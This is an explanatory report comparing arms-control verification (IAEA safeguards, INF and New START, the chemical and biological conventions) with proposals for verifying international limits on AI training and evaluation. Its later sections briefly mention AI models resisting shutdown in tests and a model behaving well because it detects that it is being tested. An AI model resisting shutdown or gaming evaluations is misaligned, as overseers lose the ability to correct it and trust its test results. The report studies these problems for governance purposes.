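Inspectors can't measure everything precisely, so they use different methods for different kinds of theft. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and the state wants to take 8 kg. If it empties four cans, a quick weighing of every can will reveal the theft. If it takes 80 g from each of 100 cans, a quick weighing may miss the difference, but inspectors need to measure only a few cans precisely. A random sample of 22 has a 90% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>22</sup>) of including at least one of the 100 cans with missing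 plutonium. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a detection probability of 90% to 95%.

The 8 kg in this example is what the agency calls a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* lists these quantities, along with estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components. Those estimates determine how often inspectors must visit.

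| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Usual interval between checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as a pure compound | The same | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 12 months |

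A monthly inspection could come too late, since a state with everything ready could finish the bomb components within ten days of the last visit. The IAEA partly makes up for this with visits at random times. Baker also reports criticism that the quantities are too high, because a state could make a bomb with between an eighth and a half as much material.

The system is cheap. The IAEA's verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million, less than Anthropic now earns in a day.

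### Failures to detect and failures to respond

A verification system can fail because nobody notices a violation or because nobody stops it. Better inspections can help only with the first problem.

| Case | Who found the violation | Did the response end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's nuclear programme | Inspectors, but only after Iraq's defeat in 1991 | Yes |
| North Korea's plutonium, 1992 | IAEA inspectors | No |
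| Iran's secret nuclear sites, 2002 | An exiled opposition group | For a few years |
| Soviet biological weapons | Defectors | Only around the time the Soviet Union collapsed |
| Syria's chemical weapons | Inspectors, following up reports of attacks | Only in part |
| Russia's banned missile, 2014 | US intelligence | No |

Iraq is the clearest case of safeguards failing to detect a weapons program. It came close to making a nuclear weapon while under safeguards, working partly in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited. The original safeguards agreements covered only the facilities that a state declared. According to Baker, negotiators left this gap because they expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, thought few states could build a complete set of them, and considered searches of undeclared sites politically unacceptable.

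The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that adopts it has to report more of its nuclear activities, including the manufacture of centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit almost any location at 24 hours' notice and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. More than half of the NPT's non-nuclear states have adopted the protocol, but it is optional, so a state that plans to cheat can decline.

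In North Korea, inspectors detected cheating 14 years before the country tested a bomb, but other governments could not agree on a response that worked. The inspectors' first visits in 1992 showed that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It then refused them access to two suspected waste sites, and the IAEA referred the matter to the Security Council. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

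### Iran until November 2026

Iran's case combines both kinds of failure. The IAEA missed its secret sites until the exile group exposed them, then confirmed violations and referred the country to the Security Council. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the resulting sanctions led to the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections. The IAEA found that Iran was still complying when the United States withdrew in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits only after the United States reimposed sanctions.

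Inspectors have not been able to visit the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Before the attack, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). This contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA should check such material every month, but by mid-November 2026 it had not been able to for 17 months.

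The IAEA also does not know the location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board in November 2026 that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge". Safeguards depend on an unbroken series of counts, seals and recordings. After a long gap, inspectors can measure what remains but may not be able to determine what is missing.

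Iran says talks on monitoring cannot proceed while the US president threatens to attack its nuclear sites. It has also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about the programme. These objections may be pretexts, but a government that expects more air strikes has a reason to keep the location of its uranium secret. The earlier strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants and ended the inspections that had kept track of what those plants produced.

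### Treaties between the United States and Russia

The nuclear powers have never accepted full IAEA safeguards. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes that, under voluntary agreements, the agency inspects only selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the NPT. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other to limit their own arsenals.

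The first US-Soviet arms control agreements, in 1972, relied on national technical means, which are satellites and other methods a state can use to monitor another without its cooperation. These were adequate for missiles in fixed silos. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned smaller land-based missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night and avoid satellites, so the two sides agreed to on-site inspections. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived next to a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what left its gates, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes this arrangement in a study of 33 arms control treaties.

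In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, which Russia denied. US intelligence had found the violation, but five years of complaints didn't persuade Russia to give up the missile, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a research group sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The INF case gives this argument some support, though the withdrawal also freed Russia to deploy the missile openly.

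START I, in force from 1994, and New START, in force from 2011, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Each side reported the location of its missiles and bombers, and the other checked a sample on short-notice visits. New START allowed 18 inspections a year. Russia stopped them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. The inspections had worked well enough, but they ended because of a conflict that was not about arms control.

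New START expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that there was no dialogue when the six months ended. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, according to the article, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

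China is resisting a three-way treaty with the United States and Russia, partly because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). In November the three countries' presidents agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state media article *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026). For now, no treaty limits the two largest arsenals or provides for inspecting them.

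### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspections. The Soviet Union ratified it and then expanded a secret programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only from scientists who began defecting in 1989. A closed state can therefore run a large secret project for more than a decade, which is a reason not to rely too much on AI whistleblowers.

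Governments later negotiated a verification scheme for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly to protect companies' trade secrets. Biotechnology is hard to inspect because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons.

Chemical weapons have a much stronger inspection system. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of another at 12 hours' notice, which the other may not refuse. No member has ever requested one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that challenge inspections tend to go unused when the suspect has a powerful ally.

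Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. Inspections substantially reduced its stockpile, but investigators later found that Syrian forces had continued to carry out chemical attacks. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Russia's support in the Security Council blocked tougher measures, according to Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*.

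### How strong is the record?

Despite this history, Baker's main finding is that the strongest widely used system for each kind of nuclear agreement has had no known major failures. The three systems are IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, inspections under the INF and START treaties, and the global sensor network that monitors for nuclear tests.

The finding is accurate but rests on few cases. Baker knows of only one state, Iran, that pursued a weapons programme while the Additional Protocol applied to it, and of only one serious secret violation of the treaties with extensive inspections. The sensors detected all six of North Korea's tests. If a system has caught *n* attempts out of *n*, the highest miss rate that is still consistent with that record at the 95% level is

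1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

After six detections and no known misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. After a single detection, it could be as high as 95%. Missed attempts may also never become known, which would make a detection record look better than it is. The sensors' record doesn't have this bias, because North Korea announced its tests.

The shortage of attempts to cheat may be a success, since states that expect to get caught have less reason to try. But states choose whether to accept strong inspections, and those that intend to cheat are less likely to accept them. The IAEA is also cautious about concluding that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities. For 2021, it had not finished evaluating 60 of the 132 states with an Additional Protocol. Baker thinks the agency could not reliably find secret sites without tips from national intelligence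 services, so they deserve part of the credit.

Baker also counts only a failure to detect violations as a failure. Iran's refusal of access since 2025 does not contradict his finding of "no known major failures", because Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. But the finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because the system works only while the inspected state consents. For AI, his result supports the claim that states can build good detection systems for a physical technology, given time, but it does not show that detection would stop a violator.

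### When inspection is itself a threat

States could in principle remove any doubt about their compliance by letting inspectors go everywhere. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse because inspectors would also see things unrelated to the agreement. Access good enough to reassure a rival may also show the rival which secrets to steal or which targets to strike.

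Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. In simplified form, let *s* be the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and *m* the chance that monitoring catches it if it has not yet succeeded. Let *V* be what the first state would lose if the deal collapsed, *B* its gain from new weapons compared with being caught and punished, and *c* the cost of arming. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the state has no reason to cheat if

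(*s* + *m*(1 − *s*))*V* ≥ *sB* − *c*.

With *s* = 0.1, *V* = 10, *B* = 60 and *c* = 1, the monitoring state will be satisfied only if there is enough openness for monitoring to catch cheating at least 44% of the time. If *B* rises to 80, the minimum is 67%.

There is also a limit to how much monitoring the other state can safely allow, because beyond some point the monitor learns enough to profit from attacking. If this point comes at a detection rate of 60%, the two states can make a deal when *B* is 60 but not when it is 80. If satellites and spies alone can reach the required rate, the states don't need inspections and the conflict doesn't arise.

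In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited battleships by treaty without any inspections, because the ships took years to build in open shipyards. They couldn't do the same for air forces, because civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to bombers and only close inspection would have revealed the switch. Britain opposed such inspections because they would have exposed the weakness of its defences, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

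The trade-off was worst in Iraq after 1991. To be sure that Saddam Hussein had given up his weapons, inspectors needed to search his palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons. But he lived in the palaces, the same office protected him, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. He obstructed the inspections although he had no such weapons left, and American officials took the obstruction as proof of guilt. Investigators after the 2003 war thought he had wanted Iran to remain unsure whether he still had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject this explanation, partly on the basis of captured recordings in which his officials discussed the risk inspections posed to the regime.

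Better-designed inspections can sometimes verify compliance without exposing military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", and then realised it could not accept the same terms at home. Under the INF Treaty, each side instead stationed inspectors outside one of the other's factories. At Votkinsk, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that politics also matters, because rivals who expect to be deceived risk an intensively verified agreement mainly when domestic upheaval makes the other side's intentions uncertain. Gorbachev's reforms arguably had this effect.

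The trade-off is therefore worst when the restricted item is small, easy to hide or similar to civilian goods, and when it shares a building with other secrets. AI meets most of these conditions. A data centre that trains a commercial model may also serve an intelligence agency. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that better monitoring could even make an agreement harder, because AI that spots a forbidden training run in a stream of data can also work out a laboratory's schedule or a country's reserves of computing power. States would then share less, which would leave more doubt and lead to demands for more access.

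How much doubt to accept is a political decision. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They settled for a treaty that allowed underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

**Scarce inputs.** The comparison is strongest on inputs, because frontier AI depends on specialised chips that few companies can make. Like enriched uranium, the chips are expensive and concentrated in a few places. But they emit no radiation that inspectors could detect, and the amount needed for a dangerous result keeps changing. The 25 kg figure for uranium-235 comes from physics, so it stays fixed. If it fell sixfold a year, as the compute needed for a given AI ability may, it would be about 4 kg after one year and 0.7 kg after two, and inspectors would have to look for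 ever smaller thefts.

Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Coe and Vaynman argue that a ban on producing nuclear material is easier to verify than a ban on turning it into bombs, because production takes large plants and a long time, while a small team can build a bomb almost anywhere. Training a frontier model resembles producing the material, while modifying or running one afterwards is more like building the bomb. Most shutdown rules apply to models that already exist, so they are closer to the ban that is harder to verify.

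Nuclear accounting works because stolen plutonium shows up as a shortfall in the records. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so even a perfect inventory would show nothing missing. Inspectors could therefore use this method to track chips, but not models.

Power reactors normally use uranium enriched to about 5%, and weapons need about 90%, so inspectors can tell the two apart by measuring enrichment. Sarin is even simpler because it has no civilian use. AI has no such dividing line, since a model that writes medical software may also be able to break into a hospital's servers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how this overlap affects arms control. AI's military uses look like its civilian ones, and it is deeply integrated into ordinary industry. According to Daley's summary of the paper, these are the two features that make a technology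 hard to verify.

Private ownership is less of an obstacle to inspection than it seems. The IAEA has inspected commercial nuclear plants for decades, and according to an agency history that Baker cites, there is no known substantiated leak of confidential safeguards information. When other countries worried that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, the nuclear powers volunteered their own commercial plants for inspection. Hiring inspectors may be harder. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

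The rules for chemical weapons inspections date from 1997 and still largely work. After the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme, it took six years to agree the Additional Protocol, and many states have still not adopted it. AI developers replace their leading models several times in six years, so an AI agreement would need inspectors who can change their methods without every member ratifying a new text.

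New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Hiding 100 more would have been a serious violation, but it would have increased the arsenal by only 6% and left the other side able to retaliate. Small violations therefore made little military difference, and inspectors had time to find large ones. By contrast, as Daley points out, a country that expects a secret lead in AI to be decisive has little reason to accept monitoring while it is ahead. Nobody knows whether AI leads last long enough to be decisive. If competitors keep catching up within months, as they have so far, AI is closer to the nuclear case than Daley's argument implies.

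AI inspectors would also need access to different countries than the IAEA's inspectors do. IAEA safeguards are strictest for states without nuclear weapons, while an AI agreement would mainly have to restrain the United States and China, which already have the technology. In this respect the INF and New START treaties are better models than the IAEA, because they limited the weapons of countries that already had them.

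### An "IAEA for AI"

OpenAI's Sam Altman and others have suggested the IAEA as a model for an international AI body. Critics call the idea unworkable because the technologies differ, enforcement would be weak and the leading states would not submit to it. Wasil adds that governments created the IAEA after two atomic bombs had shown everyone the danger, whereas experts still disagree about how AI could cause a catastrophe. He does not reject the model but warns that it leaves enforcement to the great powers, any one of which can protect a violator or abandon an agreement.

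Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, avoids the question of a new agency and asks which of the IAEA's tools would be useful without one. She examines 24 and discusses three in detail:

| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility, according to Krawec |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information about nuclear programmes | Database of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High |
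| Voluntary reports beyond a state's legal duties | Extra disclosures by developers about compute, tests and incidents | Medium |
| Itemised list of all nuclear material at a plant | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low |

The easiest tools are the least useful against cheating. A public database could help researchers notice a large new data centre, but it would not have revealed the unreleased model behind most of the July 2026 attack, and a developer that wants to hide something will leave it out of a voluntary report. A hardware list would make lying much harder, because an inspector could disprove a false one by counting the chips in one building, but it needs an authority that can demand the list and send the inspector.

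In the treaties Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, bilateral agreements nearly always used the parties' own inspectors, while multilateral ones used an international body about ten times as often as bilateral ones did. They propose a new organisation that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. This would address the weakness of challenge inspections, because an anomaly would trigger an inspection automatically and no government would have to accuse a powerful rival or its ally. But states would have to agree in advance to admit inspectors to their data centres whenever the automated monitoring raised an alarm.

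Baker recommends starting with a limited system that inspectors can expand later. Every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones. He also thinks states need ways to check chips without revealing their owners' secrets before they can negotiate seriously. States found the political will to close the largest gap in nuclear safeguards only after Iraq had nearly built a bomb.

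## How states could check one another's AI computing

If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of AI models, each would want to check for itself that the other was complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* divides verification into three tasks: finding the computing power, checking that nobody is using it for a forbidden training run, and checking that a reported evaluation of a model is genuine. The third task is the most relevant to shutdown evasion, but it is also the least developed.

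### Why proposals track chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and chips. Data and algorithms fit on a disk that one person can carry, but the chips fill buildings and come from very few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and three firms produce the fast memory AI chips need. An inspectorate that watched these few factories could track nearly every new AI chip from the day it was made.

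*Mechanisms to Verify* advises against relying on the alternative of looking for data centres, because the world has tens of thousands of them and only a small fraction hold AI chips. Developers are also learning to train one model across several sites, so a few modest buildings may be able to replace one conspicuous one.

The studies measure computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at the usual precision. In practice, a training run gets perhaps 40% of that, or about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second.

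### Counting the declared chips

The low-technology method works much like nuclear accounting. Each state declares its AI data centres and keeps a register of every chip in them. Inspectors visit, compare a random sample of serial numbers with the register, and install cameras to stop anyone removing chips between visits. If 5% of the registered chips are missing, a random sample of 60 from the register has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. *Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that states could have a register and inspections working within a year. The main obstacle is political, because foreign inspectors would enter buildings that hold commercial and perhaps military secrets.

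The high-technology method checks a chip's location by having servers in known places send it a message and time the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives two milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip must be within 300 km of the server. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

However, the chip signs each reply with a secret key stored inside it, and a smuggler who extracts that key can use a decoy in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. H100s have such a key, but it is unclear how well it is protected. *Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that states would need two to four years to build a location system they could trust.

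A faster option is to put existing chips in sealed enclosures, each with a small security processor that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The same study estimates that developing the enclosures would take one to two years, and producing and fitting them another year. Installers would need access to each chip once, and each government would have to be confident that the other had not built in a secret way around the enclosure.

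### Finding the hidden chips

These methods cover only the chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden chips are the system's weakest point, because small clusters look like ordinary buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of that size |
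| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The best evidence on detecting data centres by satellite comes from software that classifies buildings in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The 10-megawatt threshold is rough because the sample included so few small centres. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods.

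Electricity records are of limited use for finding AI data centres, because a 10-megawatt load that runs day and night could instead come from a smelter, a paper mill or one of at least 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. A state hiding a cluster could also generate its power on site.

Sales records can show who bought AI chips, even if they don't show where the chips are. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a thousand hidden clusters of a thousand chips each.

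Informants might fill some of this gap, since people have to build, wire and run a secret site. But a small site needs few people, and the Soviet Union hid the scale of its huge biological weapons programme for years. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state hides its chips, nobody can rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be hard to hide.

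### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. One approach is to account for the chips' time. Suppose a data centre has *N* chips, each performing *f* useful FLOP per second, and *u* is the share of their time that the operator can't account for. Over a period *T*, the operator could have used up to

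*u* × *N* × *f* × *T*

If the agreed limit on computing is low, large data centres must account for almost all of their chips' time. An operator could use the unaccounted share, *u*, for a forbidden run, so the FLOP the chips could perform in that time must stay below the limit. In a year, 100,000 chips perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. If the limit is 10<sup>24</sup>, *u* must be below 0.08%, so an operator could account for 99.9% of the chips' time and still have enough left to break the rule. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup>, *u* could be nearly 8%.

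Power meters are the simplest check on these records, because training and running a model tend to draw power in different patterns. *Mechanisms to Verify* warns that a state could disguise training by making it, say, 20% slower, a delay it could easily tolerate. The check is stronger if inspectors briefly see the code, record the power pattern of a permitted task, and then watch for departures from it.

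Inspectors can also limit the connections between chips. In training, groups of chips have to exchange updates about as large as the model. For a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each, that is 2 terabytes at every step, while a page of generated text is a few kilobytes. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently train a large model together. *Mechanisms to Verify* describes this as one of the best options if states need verification soon, since it requires only network equipment, cameras and visits. The slow links would also make it harder to generate images and video, and they would no longer prevent training if developers learned to train models with much less communication.

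The most thorough check is to repeat some of the work. The operator declares every job its chips perform and gives inspectors a cryptographic commitment for each, a short code computed from the job's data. If the operator later changes the data, the code no longer matches. Inspectors pick jobs at random, run parts of them again and compare the results. If 1% of the declared work is false, 300 samples have a 95% chance of including some of it. If the operator has falsified only the 0.08% needed for the forbidden run above, inspectors need about 3,800 samples for the same chance. Repeating a job on AI chips can also give slightly different results, and an operator could try to pass off false work as this normal variation.

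Inspectors would have to do this somewhere both governments trust, because the samples include code and model weights. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the two sides build and guard together. It would run the checks and release only the result, so neither government would see the other's data. The commitments could come from security features already present in some leading chips, or from new devices attached to the network. The hardware would need to withstand attacks by both countries' best hackers, and the paper lists designing such a centre as a remaining research task.

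### Checking that an evaluation is genuine

A state could report that its new model had passed a shutdown test when it had tested a version less likely to resist shutdown. An inspector watching the test could confirm the score but not which model produced it. Interviews and whistleblowers may help, since the engineers who prepared the tested model know whether it is the one their colleagues use.

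Cryptographic commitments could let an inspecting government verify that the model it tests is the one the developer uses. The developer commits to the weights it uses in practice, and the chip that runs the test confirms that it has loaded the same ones. The test runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's data from the other. The government can then keep its questions secret, so that nobody can train the model on them, and the developer can be confident that the test won't copy its weights.

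The same weights can give very different results in shutdown tests under different instructions, as Palisade Research's experiments showed. The commitment would therefore have to cover the standing instructions and the software that gives the model its tools, as well as the weights, and inspectors would have to confirm that all three matched the version in everyday use.

*Mechanisms to Verify* says that simple versions of this technology are likely soon, but that current chips probably could not resist a determined state. Even a perfect system would only prove that a particular model got a particular score. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's March 2026 *Summary* of the longer study says that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. If a model behaved well because it detected the test, the result would be genuine but would mislead both governments.

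### Where the studies disagree

Two other large studies came out in July 2025, a month after *Mechanisms to Verify* appeared in its current form. One was Harack and colleagues' report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The other, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six "layers" of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work.

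| Study | Available soonest | What takes longer | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify* | Registers, inspections, limits on connections | Secure location checks: 2 to 4 years | Better algorithms and training spread over many sites |
| Harack and colleagues | Devices outside the chip: perhaps months | Rules on data-centre computing: about 5 years of serious effort | New security features inside chips |
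| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | The three technical layers: no date given | States could get around the technical layers until much more research is done |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Monitoring of known and newly made chips | Better ways to find small clusters | Hidden chips |

Researchers disagree most sharply over whether states could verify limits on AI computing now. *Mechanisms to Verify* argues that many agreements are probably feasible even if governments need them very soon. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious work. Both studies expect well-resourced states to cheat. They differ mainly on how much access governments will grant. *Mechanisms to Verify* argues that inspectors inside data centres can often make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues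 want a system that would also work for military and intelligence computing, where no government is likely to admit a rival's inspectors. Commercial data centres could therefore come under an agreement years before military ones, but a state that wanted to cheat would then use its military data centres.

Baker and colleagues think building checks into the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful, because nobody can examine the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. China and the United States would therefore have to trust chips designed by each other's companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei. Devices outside the chip seem more promising for the next few years, since the two countries can make them from simpler components and inspect them together.

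Baker and colleagues describe their six verification layers as largely independent, so even weak layers could together detect cheating well. But until the technical layers work, a cheating state has to worry only about informants, interviews and spies, and it can reduce the risk from all three by using a small, loyal team.

Agreement among the three studies deserves some caution because they share contributors. Aaron Scher co-wrote *Mechanisms to Verify* and contributed to Harack and colleagues' report, and Miles Brundage contributed to both July studies. Harack and colleagues' five years also start only when governments begin serious work. If governments had begun when the report came out, the five years would end in mid-2030.

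### A draft treaty and its arithmetic

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have written out what a strict agreement might say. They work at MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt to the development of superhuman AI, and they acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. Its main terms are:

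- Nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or spend more than 10<sup>23</sup> on further training of a model that already exists.
- Training above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only approved methods.
- States must register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a monitored site or monitor it where it is.
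- States must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

The ban starts at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in American laws. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model from 2024 that took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The limit is low to leave a margin for better algorithms.

At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second per chip, the limits work out as follows:

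| Chips | Time to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 16 to 32 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 1 to 2 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 10 to 20 megawatts |

Someone with 16 unregistered chips could therefore reach the monitored range in under three weeks but would need years to break the ban. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume the chips use faster, less precise arithmetic. On either assumption, 16 chips are too slow to be much of a threat, but a hidden cluster of about 1,000 could break the ban in a month while using no more power than a large hospital.

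A higher limit would be much easier to verify. A state willing to train in secret for a year would need about 80 chips to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, 8,000 to reach 10<sup>26</sup> and 80,000 to reach 10<sup>27</sup>. Eighty chips fit in a container, but 80,000 use as much electricity as a town, so satellites would be much more useful for finding them. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set their ban at 10<sup>27</sup>. But most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so a ban at 10<sup>27</sup> would not have stopped them. Negotiators would have to choose between a limit they could verify and one that covered the models they were worried about.

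The draft has weaknesses of its own. It gives states 120 days to register all clusters above 16 chips, but its appendix expects registration of those between 16 and 100 to take two years. An inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council. At first the only members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. The provision is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty doesn't let the suspected state refuse.

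### Smuggling as a test of tracking

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the results show how well governments can currently track chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), an American think tank, was that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

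Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also estimated sales inside China from the number of dealers and the size of their orders. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000, which is close for estimates of an illegal trade. The result still depends heavily on a guess that about a quarter of smuggling is detected.

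According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

For a treaty, the total number of chips matters less than how few a cheat would need. If 6,600 chips, one per cent of 660,000, were gathered in one place, they could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in under five days. China would have to declare chips that it was never supposed to have, and those would be the easiest to omit.

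Hardly anyone has tried tracking chips, so the figures don't show that it's hopeless. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through another company. According to the indictment, that company couldn't have stored or used all the servers it was buying, so a visit to its premises might have exposed the scheme. Selling the chips is also legal in China, so smugglers need to evade only the US government. Under a treaty, both governments would have agreed to look for them.

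### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring location checks on exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to have a way to tell whether someone has diverted their advanced chips, which could be an inspection, a statement from the company or a signal from the chip. As of 8 December 2026, the House's annual defence bill included the act and Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

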